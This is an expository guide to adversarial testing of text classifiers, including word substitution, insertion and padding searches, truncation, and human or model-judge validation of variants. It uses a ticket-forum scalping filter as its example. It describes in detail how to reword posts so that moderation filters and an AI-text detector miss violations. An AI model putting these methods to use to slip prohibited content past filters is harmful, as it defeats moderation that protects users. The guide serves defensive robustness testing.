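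Testing groups of words also avoids a weakness of deletion ranking. Suppose a post on the ticket forum says "90 each, more than double face value". Either half may be enough for the filter to flag it. Deleting one word then barely lowers the score, because the other half remains. A ranking based on single deletions could therefore place all these words near the bottom.

*LBA* starts from a randomly changed text, like most hard-label methods, but improves it differently. Earlier methods settle the word at one position, move on to the next and don't return, which rules out any combination that needed a different choice earlier. *LBA* treats the search as sampling. At each step it picks one of the changed positions at random, including positions it has already revised, and proposes a random synonym. It then calculates whether the new version is worth a query. With x* for the current version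 and x' for the proposed one, the acceptance value is:

α = min(1, [π(x') · g(x* | x')] / [π(x*) · g(x' | x*)])

Here π estimates how promising a version is, and g adjusts for how the change affects similarity to the seed text. The estimate π is the product of a quality score and a score for the position just changed. In the quality score, the reduction in changed words counts for half, similarity for a quarter, and grammar and fluency for the rest. The position score grows exponentially with the number of flips found so far that involved that position, so a position involved in five flips scores about 7.4 times as high as one involved in three.

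The program compares α with a random number and queries the classifier only if α is larger, so a rejected proposal uses no queries. A version that looks worse than the current one may still be accepted, which helps the search continue when no available change looks like an improvement.

The paper tests this with BERT as the target, at budgets from 50 to 150 queries on MR and from 400 to 1,000 on IMDB. All five hard-label methods tested start with the same step, so they have the same success rate, for example 90.7 percent on MR with 50 queries, but *LBA* changes fewer words. On IMDB with 400 queries, it changed 4.21 percent of the words, compared with 14.14 percent for the next-best hard-label method. On MR with 50 queries, the figures were 14.03 and 21.56 percent. The advantage on MR shrinks as the budget grows, to 12.05 against 14.42 percent at 150 queries.

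TextFooler, which had access to the scores, flipped only 13.7 percent of the MR reviews within 50 queries. It spends about 20 of those queries on ranking and rejects candidates that lower the sentence similarity too far, so the low rate doesn't show that access to scores is a disadvantage. The hard-label methods share an opening step that checks only the part of speech, so it can flip the label quickly by changing many words.

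Some of those flips are probably not real errors. For each dataset, ten volunteers labeled 50 variants that *LBA* made with the middle budget. Their labels matched the original labels 90.6 percent of the time on IMDB but only 70.4 percent on MR. For the other hard-label methods, the labels matched less often on both datasets. For short texts, a 90 percent success rate under these conditions probably greatly overstates the number of adversarial examples.

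Different hard-label searches also succeed on different texts, so Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, run three methods in sequence. If one finds no acceptable variant, the next starts again from the seed text with the remaining budget. Seven candidate methods give 210 possible sequences. They select one using 100 film reviews and a local BERT model, then reuse it on other datasets and classifiers, where they report that it beat every individual method they tried. The strongest methods tended to succeed on the same texts, so a weaker method could add more to a sequence than another strong one. Because one method may succeed where another fails, a single failed search is weak evidence that a text is safe from rewording.

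### When no single substitution helps

All of these methods need a change to a word or a small group of words that visibly affects the classifier's output, and sometimes there isn't one. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a classifier that labels texts as human-written or machine-written. Their greedy search took substitutes from BERT and, at each step, kept the one that lowered the "machine" score most. It failed on 49 of the 50 samples because none of the swaps it tried lowered the score by a useful amount.

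They suggest that the signal is spread across the whole text, since the search should have found any giveaway words. A signal spread this way would defeat a greedy search. The log-odds of a score p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at the usual threshold of 0.5. Suppose each word in a 200-word text adds 0.05 to the log-odds, for a total of 10. If the search neutralizes 40 words, a fifth of the text, the log-odds only fall to 8 and the score is still 0.9997. Ranking the words doesn't help, because they are all equally important. If three words supplied 9 of the 10 points instead, replacing them would bring the text close to the threshold.

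Another possible explanation is that the scores were too extreme for the search to measure progress well. In another of Creanga and Dinu's tests, the machine-written texts scored 0.9999 on average before any changes, which corresponds to log-odds of about 9.2. A substitution that took the text halfway to the threshold, to log-odds of 4.6, would still leave a score of 0.99. A search that uses only the score would measure a drop of 0.01 and might well reject the substitution.

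Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, show that extreme scores alone can make a classifier look robust. They divided a film-review classifier's logits by a small constant, called a temperature, which pushed the scores toward 0 and 1 without changing any verdict. The classifier's accuracy after a TextFooler search rose from 17.82 to 54.35 percent. When they rescaled the scores to a sensible range for the search, then tried the resulting variants on the unmodified classifier, accuracy fell back to 17.82 percent.

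Raina and colleagues attribute the effect to a noisier search. With two labels, rescaling shouldn't change how the words rank by exact score, so the noise may come largely from rounding. If the classifier returns logits, or probabilities with enough decimal places, the tester can easily check for this by running the search on the log-odds instead of the score. Creanga and Dinu don't report trying this, so it's unclear from the 49 failures alone whether the signal was spread out or the score was saturated.

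Creanga and Dinu's other tests lend some support to the first explanation. After a language model had rewritten machine-written texts three times, the detector still caught 95 percent of them. Translating texts into French, then German, then back into English got only 2 percent past it. If the detector had relied on a few words and merely had extreme scores, such extensive changes should have removed those words and flipped many more verdicts. The detector seems to respond to something more general about the style, which they suggest is variety of vocabulary.

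But the same detector labeled 76.3 percent of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written at its default threshold. Part of its resistance may come from a strong tendency to label text as machine-written, since no search could find a missed detection in a classifier that gave every text that label. The detector also didn't resist every kind of edit. Replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets made it miss 41 percent of the texts.

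When a greedy search fails on nearly every text, it helps to hide random words many times and count how often the label stays the same. *PivotAttack* does this at the start of each search and abandons texts whose label almost never changes. The test needs only labels, so extreme scores don't affect it. If the label stays the same even with much of the text hidden, swapping a few words is unlikely to change it, and the tester would do better to paraphrase whole sentences or test the filter for false alarms.

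## Inserting words into a single text

A tester can add new words to a text and leave all the original ones in place. Roth and colleagues treat insertion as one of four basic ways to change a text, along with replacing, deleting and reordering words, and note that replacement is by far the most popular. Insertion can still change the meaning, though it looks safer than replacement because the original words remain. An added word can negate the words around it, qualify them, or turn them into a quotation.

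Adding "great" before "tickets" in the scalper's post doesn't change the offer. The post still breaks the forum's rule, so a filter that stops flagging it has made an error. Adding four words at the front gives "Reported this ad today: two tickets for Saturday, face value 40 dollars, yours for 90 each". The writer is now complaining about a scalper, which the rule allows, so a filter is right to stop flagging the post.

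A filter that still flags the complaint has made what *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls an "obstinate" error, in which the correct label changes but the classifier's output doesn't. In a "fickle" error, the output changes although the correct label stays the same. Searches usually look only for fickle errors, but a tester who adds words can easily check for both.

Published insertion searches, like searches that swap words, have counted edits that change a text's meaning as successful attacks. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one passage implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a character snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The second passage says that she became frustrated when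 the spell didn't work, and the correct label is "open". The search added one word to the first passage, making it "but nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier switched to "contradiction". A reader could well agree with the new label, since the edited passage suggests that the spell worked.

Sometimes the rest of the text shows whether an insertion has changed the correct label. In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) changed "not beneficial" to "not enormously beneficial" in a review of a navigation device, and the score for "negative" fell from 0.76 to 0.35. They used the model's gradients to find the words, so this was a white-box test. The new claim is weaker, because a device that is not enormously beneficial may still be of some use. But the reviewer also complains about missing services and rates the product at zero, so the review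 is still negative and the model's new prediction is wrong.

### Filling a blank beside a word

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses a masked language model to generate the added words. It goes through the text's words in much the same order as TextFooler, but places a blank to the left or right of a word instead of replacing it. BERT then generates 50 words that fit the context. The program discards very common words and any that take the sentence similarity below 0.8, then chooses among the rest as TextFooler does.

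In one example, the search changed the seed text "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which the classifier labeled negative. Two of the three added words are praise, so it isn't obvious why the label changed.

CLARE, Li and colleagues' method, considers three edits at each position. It can replace the word, insert a blank after it, or merge it with the next word by replacing both with a single blank. The filler for a merge may be one of the two original words, as when "New York" becomes "York", so a merge can also delete a word. A filler must be probable enough under the language model and keep the text similar enough to the original. CLARE picks the filler that most lowers the score of the correct label, keeps the best of the three edits at each position, and then applies the edits from strongest to weakest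 until the label flips.

The main difference is that BAE chooses a position before choosing the word to put there, while CLARE scores the finished edit. CLARE therefore takes more queries. The news items in Li and colleagues' data average 46 words, so a deletion ranking takes 46 queries for an item of average length. If ten fillers remained at every blank, CLARE could need almost 1,400 queries before applying any edit. CLARE also scores each edit on the unedited text, so the scores don't reflect how edits interact.

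Garg and Ramakrishnan compared insertion with replacement on seven datasets. The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy on the four largest, before and after the search.

| Dataset | Before | Replace only | Insert only | Either at each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 85.3% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 90.7% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 97.0% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% |
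| TREC (types of question) | 97.6% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% |

Insertion was more effective than replacement against BERT on all seven datasets, though the gap was smaller against two older kinds of network. The two methods also succeeded on different texts. On MR, the predictions for 24.3 percent of reviews flipped when the search could either insert or replace words but not when it could only replace them, and 12.9 percent flipped when it could do either but not when it could only insert.

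Some of insertion's lead probably comes from looser constraints, since only replacements had to match the original word's part of speech. Insertions also pass a similarity check more easily because they keep every original word. On MR, the average similarity was 0.958 for insertion and 0.871 for replacement. Annotators judged the sentiment on three datasets. On all three, they recovered the original label less often when the search had both replaced and inserted words than when it had only replaced them, even though the similarity scores were higher with both.

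Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Li and colleagues applied the same two constraints to both kinds of edit on 1,000 news items. Insertion alone succeeded 68.1 percent of the time and replacement alone 66.7 percent, a gap too small to mean much. Merging alone reached 47.2 percent, partly because they allowed it only within noun phrases. All three together reached 79.1 percent and changed fewer words than insertion or replacement alone. Dropping the similarity constraint raised this rate only to 82.4 percent, so that constraint evidently hadn't limited the search much. Dropping the language model's probability constraint raised it to 95.7 percent but made the text much less fluent.

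Both tests date from 2020 and used BERT or older models, but larger classifiers don't automatically resist added words. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues added ten-token suffixes to film reviews and emails, using gradients to tailor each suffix to its text (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024). On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest model in one family, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. In spam detection, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful.

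### Why added words move a score

The most obvious reason is that a classifier learns which words tend to accompany each label. In one of Li and colleagues' news items, the candidates for insertion between "cybersecurity" and "chief" included "technology" and "defense". If "technology" appeared mostly in science and technology stories in the training data, inserting it will make the classifier favor that label, whatever the story is about. About 48 percent of CLARE's insertions went into noun phrases, and Li and colleagues presume that topic classifiers rely heavily on characteristic nouns.

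Added words can also matter simply because they take up space. Some classifiers average over all the words in a text, so each new word reduces the weight of the rest. A well-known example is fastText, which *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced as a fast baseline. In the account given by *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017), the program averages the vectors of all the words and applies a linear classifier to the result. With two labels, this amounts to giving each word a fixed contribution a and adding a constant c to the average:

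log-odds = c + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Suppose c is −0.5 and, in the earlier review, "A dull film with a predictable plot", "dull" contributes 4 toward "negative", "predictable" contributes 3 and the other five words contribute nothing. The average is 7/7 = 1, so the log-odds are 0.5 and the negative score is 0.62. Adding seven neutral words halves the average to 0.5, which brings the log-odds to 0 and the score to the threshold of 0.5. An eighth flips the label. A single word strongly associated with "positive" can also flip it. If "wonderfully" contributes −4, then changing the ending to "a wonderfully predictable plot" gives an average of 3/8, log-odds of −0.125 and a score of 0.47, about the same as adding twelve neutral words. Most readers would still take the review as negative.

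If the constant c were 0, neutral words would shrink the average but never take it below 0, so no number of them could flip the label. Padding moves the score toward the one the classifier would give a text with no evidence. For a filter that looks for rare violations, the label for such a text is probably "allowed", so padding should cause missed violations more often than false alarms.

BERT classifiers don't take a plain average. They usually base the label on the final vector of a special token at the start of the text, which draws on all the others. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that this is still roughly a weighted average, and they work out the consequences for k sentences with equal weights. Write C_pair for the average cosine distance between the sentences and C_mean for their average distance from the vector of the whole text. Then

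C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

For ten sentences, C_mean rises from 0.09 when they are on much the same subject (C_pair = 0.2) to 0.47 when they are very different (C_pair = 0.8). Padding on another subject should therefore dilute a text more than the same amount on the same subject. This prediction held up fairly well in a real embedding model, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two distances. But a classifier trained to spot one kind of sentence can learn to give that sentence most of the weight, so dilution probably affects it less than a general-purpose embedding.

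Dilution also affects the tester's similarity check. *ALEE* (2026) tested how well embedding models detect a change to one sentence, and scores were on average 15.4 percent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. BAE and TextFooler partly avoid this because, as Chiang and Lee point out, they compare only the changed word and seven words on either side. However, this window can miss an added word's effect on a sentence further away.

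Long additions can push the important text out of the input. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rest is usually cut off. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, found that 12.69 percent of IMDB reviews exceed the limit. Which part they cut made little difference to accuracy. The error rate was 5.63 percent when they kept the beginning, 5.44 percent when they kept the end, and 5.42 percent when they kept some of each. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens when classifying texts by policy topic.

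Those results are reassuring only for ordinary texts, where the first few hundred words usually reveal the topic or opinion. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested texts without such early clues. Their model, Laya, answers multiple-choice questions about a text and by default reads no more than 512 tokens, including the question. They hid a short, decisive passage in about 1,800 tokens of filler. When the passage lay beyond the limit, the model was right 26.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.0 percent for guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57 whether it had read the passage or not. A tester therefore has to count tokens, because the confidence score doesn't show whether the classifier read the whole text.

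### Controls for length, position and order

A flip doesn't show which of these causes is at work, and they call for different repairs. The tester can separate them by varying one thing at a time. Suppose a classifier gives the dull-film review a negative score of 0.81, and the tester adds a sentence that has no bearing on the film's quality. The scores here are invented:

| Version | Negative score |
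|---|---|
| Seed text | 0.81 |
| "My sister chose it for her birthday" added at the end | 0.44 |
| Neutral text of the same length at the end: "The screening started at seven on Tuesday" | 0.73 |
| The birthday sentence at the start instead | 0.47 |
| The birthday sentence at the end, with its words shuffled | 0.46 |

Length alone accounts for 0.08 of the 0.37 drop. Moving or shuffling the sentence makes little difference, so the classifier is probably responding to particular words, perhaps "birthday". If the shuffled version had scored 0.73, the phrase as a whole would have been responsible. Any difference in the last two rows rules out a classifier that only averages word vectors, because position and order can't affect its score. The neutral text should have the same number of tokens as the inserted sentence, not just the same number of words, because the classifier's limit applies to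 tokens.

A neutral control can show that an obvious explanation is wrong. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, had noticed that classifiers often answered "contradiction" when the text contained words such as "not". To test this, they appended "and false is not true" to the second passage, which leaves the correct label unchanged. One model's accuracy fell from 70.2 to 51.4 percent, but appending "and true is true" instead, which contains no negation, still lowered it to 57.0 percent. Across their six models, the drop with the phrase without "not" was between half and 86 percent as large as the drop with the negated phrase. The extra errors were mostly wrong answers of "neutral" rather than "contradiction", and Naik and colleagues concluded that the added words had mattered more than the negation.

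Position can matter even when nothing is cut off. Khan and T kept the document's length fixed and moved the decisive passage. Accuracy was 60.5 percent with the passage at the start and 38.4 percent with 100 tokens of office boilerplate in front of it, and a limit of 2,048 tokens didn't help. The kind of filler mattered too. A version of the model trained on long documents led one trained on short texts by 27.6 points with office boilerplate, theKind of filler used in its training, and by 13.2 points with encyclopedic filler, but trailed it by 2.0 points with filler from other classification tasks. The tester should therefore use several kinds of neutral text as controls rather than a single sentence.

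The control also needs as many attempts as the search. A search that tries 500 insertions and reports the best will beat a single neutral sentence even if its choices are no better than chance. Howe and colleagues addressed this with a baseline that appends ten random tokens and keeps drawing new ones until the label flips or the query budget runs out. For a search that adds ordinary words, the equivalent is to draw neutral sentences of the same length under the same budget, and to credit the search only with flips beyond those the neutral sentences produce.

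## Checking that a variant keeps its meaning and its correct label

When a search flips a classifier's label, the tester still has to check whether the new label is wrong. People judge this best, but a single search can go through hundreds of candidates, so programs check them first. Most published methods combine a few automatic checks. Each check misses some bad variants, so people then need to label at least a sample of the remaining flips.

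### What the automatic checks miss

The check that requires the least computation compares only the old word and the new one. It takes their vectors from a counter-fitted embedding and rejects the swap if their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) is below a minimum. Jin and colleagues' paper gives TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5, so anyone reusing the method should look up the value in their copy of the code.

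Chiang and Lee tested whether any minimum similarity score could work well. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items and tested how well the score separated synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of words, one kind at a time. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area |
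|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the original word | 0.433 |

The check works well against opposites, which counter-fitting pushes apart, and against unrelated words. It catches few synonyms used in the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in a film review, because each word has only one vector. The last figure is below chance because other forms of a word tend to score higher than its synonyms. Raising the minimum score therefore removes "commend" before "recommends".

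The second check compares sentence embeddings of the original and the variant, either for the whole text or for a window around the changed word. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item with substitutes of a single kind, such as synonyms, antonyms or random common words. They then measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and published methods often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for good and bad substitutes overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

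Chiang and Lee point out that most sentence encoders never learn to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. Newer encoders have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that one-word changes moved sentence vectors less than expected. Using an antonym instead of a synonym changed the angle between the vectors by about 50 percent in SimCSE but only about 15 percent in OpenELM. To compare encoders before choosing one, a tester can write a few dozen pairs of posts in which one changed word alters the correct label and a few dozen in which it doesn't, then check whether each encoder's scores differ between the two sets.

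A part-of-speech check requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. This helps keep the sentence grammatical but does little to preserve its meaning, since "riveting" and "baffling" are both adjectives. The check can also miss grammatical errors. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler, which uses this check, changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

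Some methods also run a grammar checker, usually the open-source program LanguageTool. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item. A language model trained to judge grammar may do no better. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested one based on BERT in *Elephant in the Room*, and it rated jumbled words as very acceptable.

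A high similarity minimum favors other forms of the original word, and the grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors, so the variants that pass strict checks are often the seed text with a wrong word ending. These errors are fairly harmless if the variant only has to keep its correct label. One of Morris and colleagues' strictly checked variants changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and the classifier's label goes from negative to positive. The review is still negative, so the classifier has made a real error.

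Bad variants that pass the checks are a bigger problem, and a search makes them more common than the checks' error rates suggest. If a check wrongly passes 2 percent of bad substitutes, a search that tries 200 of them will get about four past it. A substitute that reverses the meaning is also especially likely to change the classifier's prediction, and the search keeps any substitute that does.

### Setting the thresholds by human judgment

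Morris and colleagues looked for thresholds that matched human judgment. They first divided the constraints on a variant into four kinds, which they illustrated with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Semantics: the variant should mean the same. "A winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the variant should contain no new errors. "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one but keeps the meaning.
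- Overlap: the variant should share most of its characters with the original. Heavy misspelling breaks this.
- Non-suspicion: readers should not suspect that someone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but the word "gonna" looks out of place in Shakespeare.

A test need not impose all four. Someone studying misspellings would limit the number of changed characters but wouldn't require correct spelling.

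Morris and colleagues checked whether variants from TextFooler and from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search preserved the original text's meaning. Crowd workers saw the original and the variant side by side and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4, which stands for "agree". TextFooler's variants averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's averaged 2.70.

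The wording of this question matters. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and Morris and colleagues warn that people give high similarity ratings to sentences that share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Even with the better wording, only about five of the ten workers who rated each pair chose the same answer on average, so one person's rating of one variant is weak evidence.

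The variants did little better on the other constraints. LanguageTool found more errors than in the original text in 50 percent of TextFooler's variants and 32 percent of the genetic search's. Workers shown a shuffled set of original film reviews and TextFooler variants told them apart correctly 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

To set a word-similarity threshold, Morris and colleagues asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, and settled on 0.9. Using that threshold, they generated variants at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate them. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The 0.98 threshold applies to the encoder they used, a version of BERT trained to measure similarity, so a tester with a different encoder would need to repeat the rating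 process.

The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT under its original constraints, under the stricter set (the two new thresholds plus LanguageTool), and under the stricter set with one check removed at a time.

| Dataset | Original | Stricter | No word check | No sentence check | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
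| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

The average meaning ratings rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, which left the Yelp variants still slightly below the proposed minimum. In the shuffled test, workers' accuracy dropped to 58.8 percent. The word check accounted for most of the effect, and the grammar check for very little.

Strict thresholds also remove good variants, so the stricter search's lower success rate does not show that nearly all of the original successes were invalid. In one published example, the original search changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which alters the criticism. In another, it changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the classifier's label went from negative to positive, though most readers would probably consider the two phrases equally lukewarm. The stricter search found no variant for either review.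 The 13.9 percent on IMDB is better understood as the success rate of a strict search than as the share of reviews that have a valid adversarial example.

### Asking readers for the label

Judgments of meaning only indirectly test whether a variant keeps its correct label, but people can also judge the label directly. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label film and service reviews as positive or negative. The reviews were at most 50 words long, and the variants came from nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT classifiers. Each participant labeled five variants mixed with five originals, and no variant appeared with its own original.

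Participants gave the correct label to 71.86 percent of the variants and 88.78 percent of the originals. They also judged whether a computer had altered the text. In a later part of the survey, they saw both versions and rated from 1 to 4 how well the variant preserved the meaning.

| Method | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic search (IGA) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
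| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic search (FGA) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm (PSO) | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

For the first four methods, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the share for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, it was close to chance. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack get their words from a masked language model, while TextFooler and the faster genetic search use counter-fitted vectors, which rarely yield antonyms. In this study at least, the source of the candidate words seems to have mattered a great deal for validity.

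The results also show that a variant can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Participants gave TextFooler's variants only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning, but labeled nearly 86 percent of them correctly. Sentiment has only two labels, so a review can lose a lot of detail before its label changes. This gap between the two measures may be why Morris and colleagues' results look so much worse for TextFooler than these do. Someone who cares only about the label would reject too many variants by also requiring the same meaning.

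Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and the share of variants that people labeled correctly. Limiting the number of changed words therefore doesn't protect the label. Adding the single word "not", for example, can reverse a review. The survey also gives another reason to distrust grammar checkers. Participants who saw both versions said that the edit had introduced errors in 40.6 percent of the variants, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7 percent.

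### Labeling against a written policy

A content filter's correct label depends on a written policy, which may require different labels for two texts that mean nearly the same thing. Suppose the ticket forum also forbids insults against other members but allows members to criticize each other's posts. Changing "You're an idiot, that seat has no view" to "You're mistaken, that seat has no view" removes the insult but still says that the other member is wrong about the seat, so a filter that stops flagging the post is working properly.

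An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. If "90 each" becomes "90 for both" in the scalper's post, the price falls by half, which is a large change in meaning. But each ticket now costs 45 dollars, still above its face value of 40, so the post still breaks the rule. A semantic check should reject this variant, although it would be a good test of the filter.

The tester therefore needs people to apply the policy itself. Xu and colleagues' survey is a useful model. They regard label preservation as inherently a human decision, and their annotators saw only the variant when they labeled its sentiment, with "cannot tell" as a third option. Annotators saw the original only for a separate question about whether the variant was a good paraphrase. They first had to score at least 80 percent on a quiz, and they answered further questions with known answers throughout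 the task. The researchers also collected labels for 50 unedited reviews as a baseline.

For a filter, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Give each annotator the written policy and some worked examples, but not the filter's verdict, the seed text or any sign of which texts a program has edited.
2. Mix the flips with unedited posts that break the rule, unedited posts that don't, and some variants that failed to flip the filter. Otherwise annotators may learn that odd wording usually means a particular answer.
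3. Make sure nobody sees two versions of the same post, because a memory of the first would influence their judgment of the second.
4. Have at least three people label each text independently as "prohibited", "allowed" or "cannot tell".
5. Measure how well they agree before combining their answers.
6. Settle ties by a rule written down in advance.

The unedited posts help check the annotators and the policy. If people disagree with the recorded labels of many originals, either the policy is unclear or the records are wrong, and the labels on the variants will be no more reliable. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* similarly used originals as a baseline when its 349 raters judged whether the rewrites had kept their meaning.

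A raw percentage of agreement can mislead because annotators sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators agree on 86 posts out of 100. If each calls half the posts prohibited, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. If each calls only 10 posts prohibited, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.04/0.18, about 0.22. In the second case, they agree that most posts are harmless but mostly disagree about which ones break the rule. Kappa is easier to interpret when the sample has similar numbers of prohibited and harmless posts. With three or more annotators, the tester can average kappa over the pairs or use a statistic designed for larger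 groups, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

With three annotators and three possible answers, each answer sometimes gets one vote. The policy's author is well placed to settle these ties, unlike the person who ran the search, who may want the flip to count. If the policy's author can't decide either, the cautious choice is to leave the variant out of the successes and record it as a gap in the policy. On the ticket forum, an edit that replaces "yours for 90 each" with "open to offers" would probably be one of these undecided cases. The post no longer includes a price and the rule doesn't cover offers, so the forum has to amend the rule before anyone can say what the filter should do.

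### When a variant has to read naturally

Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected that a computer had altered 60.33 percent of the variants and 21.43 percent of the originals. They suspected variants more often the less clear they found them, from 25.5 percent of those with the highest clarity rating to 86.8 percent of those with the lowest. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that many published attacks would fail against systems in which people also read the text.

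How much clumsy wording matters depends on the reader. A phishing email or a fake news story has to convince somebody, so if it is badly worded it fails even when it gets past the filter. Other readers don't mind. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download illegal PDF files, who know that someone has altered the document and don't care as long as the content is intact. Readers of the ticket forum are more like this. A fan who badly wants to go on Saturday will understand an oddly worded offer and may well guess why it is odd, so the variant only has to be clear enough to convey the price.

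Natural wording matters more in a search for false alarms than in a search for missed scalping. If a filter flags a face-value offer only when the wording is so strange that no member would write it, the error will hardly ever affect anyone. Testers should require natural wording in both searches if they want to know how often ordinary members encounter the filter's errors, but not if they want to know what a determined scalper could get past it.

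The tester also has to keep naturalness separate from the label. An annotator who finds a post awkward may answer "cannot tell" even when the violation is plain. Asking separate questions about the policy label and the quality of the writing helps prevent this, and lets the tester require naturalness only when the test's purpose calls for it.

### Language models as judges

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so many recent studies ask a language model whether two texts are equivalent.

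Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, define equivalence as entailment in both directions. "The tickets cost 90 dollars each" entails "The tickets cost more than 50 dollars each", but not the other way round, so the two are not equivalent. The researchers use a language model to check both directions. Running these checks at every step of searches that generate thousands of candidates would take too much computing, so they screen candidates by sentence similarity and use the model judge only on the finished variants.

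A model judge's agreement with people varies with the task and can be high when the criterion is concrete. *CIPHER* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between people and a model that judged whether an answer matched a reference answer. The model had instructions to reject any answer whose quantities differed, a rule that leaves less room for interpretation than "means the same".

The closest of these studies to policy labeling is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which a model and six people judged whether chatbot responses showed violations described in a rubric. The model agreed with people 86.7 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people agreed 88.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. This small difference in agreement could easily be noise, because there were only 90 items and kappa was 0.93 for one pair of people and 0.63 for another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*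 (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators on a given task.

Judges that return a similarity score are harder to use than ones that answer yes or no. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven language models score the similarity of pairs of texts from 0 to 100. The texts in each pair differed in only one sentence, where the researchers had added "not", replaced a name, or swapped "and" with "or". All seven models scored the negated pairs lowest and the pairs with a swapped conjunction highest, but on very different scales. For a single sentence compared with its negation, the average score ranged from 18 with GPT-4o to 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model.

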